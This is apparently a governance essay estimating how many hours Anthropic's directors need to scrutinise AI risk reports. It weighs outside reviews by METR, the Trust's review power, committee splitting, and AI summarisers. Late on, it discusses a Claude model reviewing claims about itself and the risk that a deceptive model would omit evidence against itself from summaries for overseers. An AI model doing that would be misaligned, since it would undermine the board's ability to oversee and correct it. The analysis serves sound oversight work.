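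Giving outside reviewers access can help even before they start reading, because staff may find problems while gathering the material. Anthropic had used AI agents for the search that found its three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. They recorded a fourth break-in, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Directors who had treated the original three as the complete list would have had to reopen the matter.

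Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The point about authority is the strongest, but it matters less if METR reports to people who do have authority. A board that heard from METR directly, without waiting for executives to agree on the wording, could use METR's findings to demand a delay.

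### The Trust's power to ask for a review

On April 29, 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to require a review of all or particular sections of a risk report, and to approve the reviewers. Requesting a review would take a trustee minutes, and checking the proposed reviewers perhaps two hours. Few other decisions could give a part-time trustee hundreds of hours of expert help for so little of their own time.

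The Trust had not used this power when the August report came out. There is no public sign that it has done so since, though the policy also allows a private review. Trustees may have thought a request unnecessary while Anthropic was already arranging work with METR. But a request would have triggered the formal rules, which include freedom from a general veto and a 30-day target for comments, and would have ensured that an outsider saw every section the request covered.

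The trustees are well placed to request a review because, according to Anthropic (2026), they hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Kahn expects the planned share listing to put more pressure on this unusual structure. If the trustees request reviews regularly now, a request after the listing will look less like a sign of alarm.

The Trust could make a standing request for an outside review of every risk report, which would work better than making a new decision each time. It could also require the reviewers to send their draft to the Trust and to management at the same time. If the Trust shared that draft with directors, they would have criticisms to work from while the decisions were still recent. But they would still get most of those criticisms after the executives had approved the report, unless Anthropic also moved the review earlier.

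### Changing who sits on the committee, and for how long

Committee members can divide the documents among themselves. Reading and questions take about 116 of the 191 hours, so two members who split them evenly would each spend 58. Each member would still need 75 hours for briefings, discussions and learning. Exchanging findings for an hour a month adds 12 hours, which brings each member's total to 145. With four members, each member's total falls to 116 hours.

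Dividing the reading can't bring a member's time down to 68 hours, because the shared 75 hours already exceed that. It also leaves only one director familiar with each chapter, so a member reading about biological safeguards might accept a claim that the cyber chapter contradicts. Before the Hugging Face break-in, one OpenAI team's findings never reached the leaders who needed them, and a committee that divides its reading too strictly could repeat that mistake.

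Technical training would reduce a director's total to 171 hours, but the better questions a trained director could ask probably matter more than the time saved. Accounting research provides some support for this. Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha, in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005), compared 159 US companies that had corrected their published earnings with similar companies that had not. Companies were less likely to have corrected their earnings if an independent director on the board or audit committee had financial expertise. Well-run companies may be better at recruiting experts, so the study doesn't prove that the experts prevented errors.

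Experts may be less independent, because people who understand frontier models have usually worked in the industry. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security, and Paul Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. These ties don't show that either man is biased, and excluding everyone with such a background would leave few qualified candidates. A mixed committee is therefore attractive, since a member from outside the field is more likely to ask about an assumption that all the specialists share.

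Directors could also work longer, up to the 56 days a year that a committee member would need to question everything and do the rest of the board's work. After the 2008 financial crisis, Sir David Walker considered a similar problem at British banks. His 2009 review recommended that non-executive directors of major banks expect to give at least 30 to 36 days a year, and that the chair give around two-thirds of a working week. A safety committee chair who worked as much as a bank's chair would have well over a thousand hours a year, enough to review everything in full if the chair did little else.

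Higher pay would make that role easier to fill, but a director who lives mainly on the fee has more to lose by angering the company. Payment in shares could be worse, since a delayed launch might reduce their value. A fixed salary and one long, non-renewable term would remove some of the pressure. But the director would still spend much of each week with the managers whose decisions need questioning.

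### Sending fewer matters up

The easiest way to save directors time is to send them less material. If the board left the seven lesser releases and the two single-model documents to management, a director would save 22 hours, bringing the total down to 169. Removing the quarterly complaint updates would save only four more hours, and those updates are among the few papers that originate with employees outside senior management.

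A board can safely shorten its agenda only if someone correctly decides which matters it needs to see. A release that seems minor may still need the board's attention. ChatGPT began as a "research preview", and the published risk comparisons for Sonnet 5.5, a lesser release, look inconsistent. At Blue Bell, managers did not pass the listeria results on to the board. A board can reduce the risk of missing such matters by writing the rules for what must come to it and having its own staff check a sample of what management leaves out. For instance, staff could read two of the seven lesser system cards each year, chosen at random, without telling management in advance which ones.

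### AI tools, including the developer's own

Reading takes 56 of the 191 hours, so even a perfect summariser would leave 135. A more realistic tool might cut reading by two-thirds, to 19 hours, but add 10 hours of checking its answers against the documents. That would save 27 hours and leave 164. A director might save a little more by using AI to draft questions, but would still have to study the replies.

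AI tools are well suited to some parts of the job. A tool could compare two risk reports and list every condition the newer one dropped. It could also check an executive summary against the chapters, which would probably have caught the wrong risk rating that stayed in the Fable 5 summary for sixteen days. In both cases, the tool can point to the relevant passages, and a director can read them in minutes. Asking a tool what is missing from a report is riskier, because the director has no passage to check.

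According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes. The review began with a disclosure that the model had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model assessing claims about Claude models, and called the section largely faithful.

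The review also made useful criticisms. It called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism meant to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that the model rated among the most informative about its alignment, and that the company could have described in general terms. The review disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without addressing them further.

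A director who read those two pages would have had three good questions to ask within ten minutes. They are impressive evidence that a model with enough access can help. They do not show that the model found everything important, or that it would criticise a more serious problem as freely. Anthropic wrote the instructions and chose the records the model could see.

Using a developer's own model is particularly risky because the board wants to know whether that model might deceive people. A deceptive model would have a reason to omit evidence against itself from a summary, and a director who read only the summary would not notice. Even without deception, training could make a model too ready to accept the company's explanations. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence for a future stage when AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to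 manipulate the evidence.

A board could use another company's model, but sending it an unredacted risk report might expose secrets to a competitor. Running a downloadable model on the board's own computers would avoid that risk, but the model might be less capable. Different models can also miss the same problems, so agreement between two would provide only modest reassurance.

Before relying on any tool, staff could plant a dozen new errors in an old report and count how many the tool finds. Errors that METR has already described would make a poor test, because METR's reviews might be in the model's training data. Directors would also be wise to have a named employee check the tool's work. Section 141(e) protects reliance on officers, employees, committees and other people with relevant expertise, but it is unclear whether that protection extends to a model's summary alone.

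### How far the hours fall

| Change | Hours for one director at questioning depth | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | The director runs out of time |
| Staff that answers to the board | 131 | Staff overlook a problem or adopt management's assumptions |
| Outside reviews of both risk reports | 185 | Findings arrive after decisions |
| Two members divide the reading and questions | 145 | Contradictions between chapters go unnoticed |
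| Four members divide them | 116 | The same, with each member seeing less |
| Technically trained director | 171 | Close ties to the industry |
| Fewer matters sent up | 169 | Management misjudges what is important |
| AI tools | 164 | Omissions that the director can't see |

These savings overlap, so their sum overstates the total. If two members had their own staff, divided the remaining reading and questions, and used one monthly hour both to meet the analysts and to exchange findings, each would need about 109 hours. Four members working the same way would need 98 each, just under the top of the 25-to-100-hour range for a committee member. If all four had technical training, each would need 78. Anthropic could not form that committee from its October 2026 board, because the committee would need all four outside directors, and none of them works as an AI researcher.
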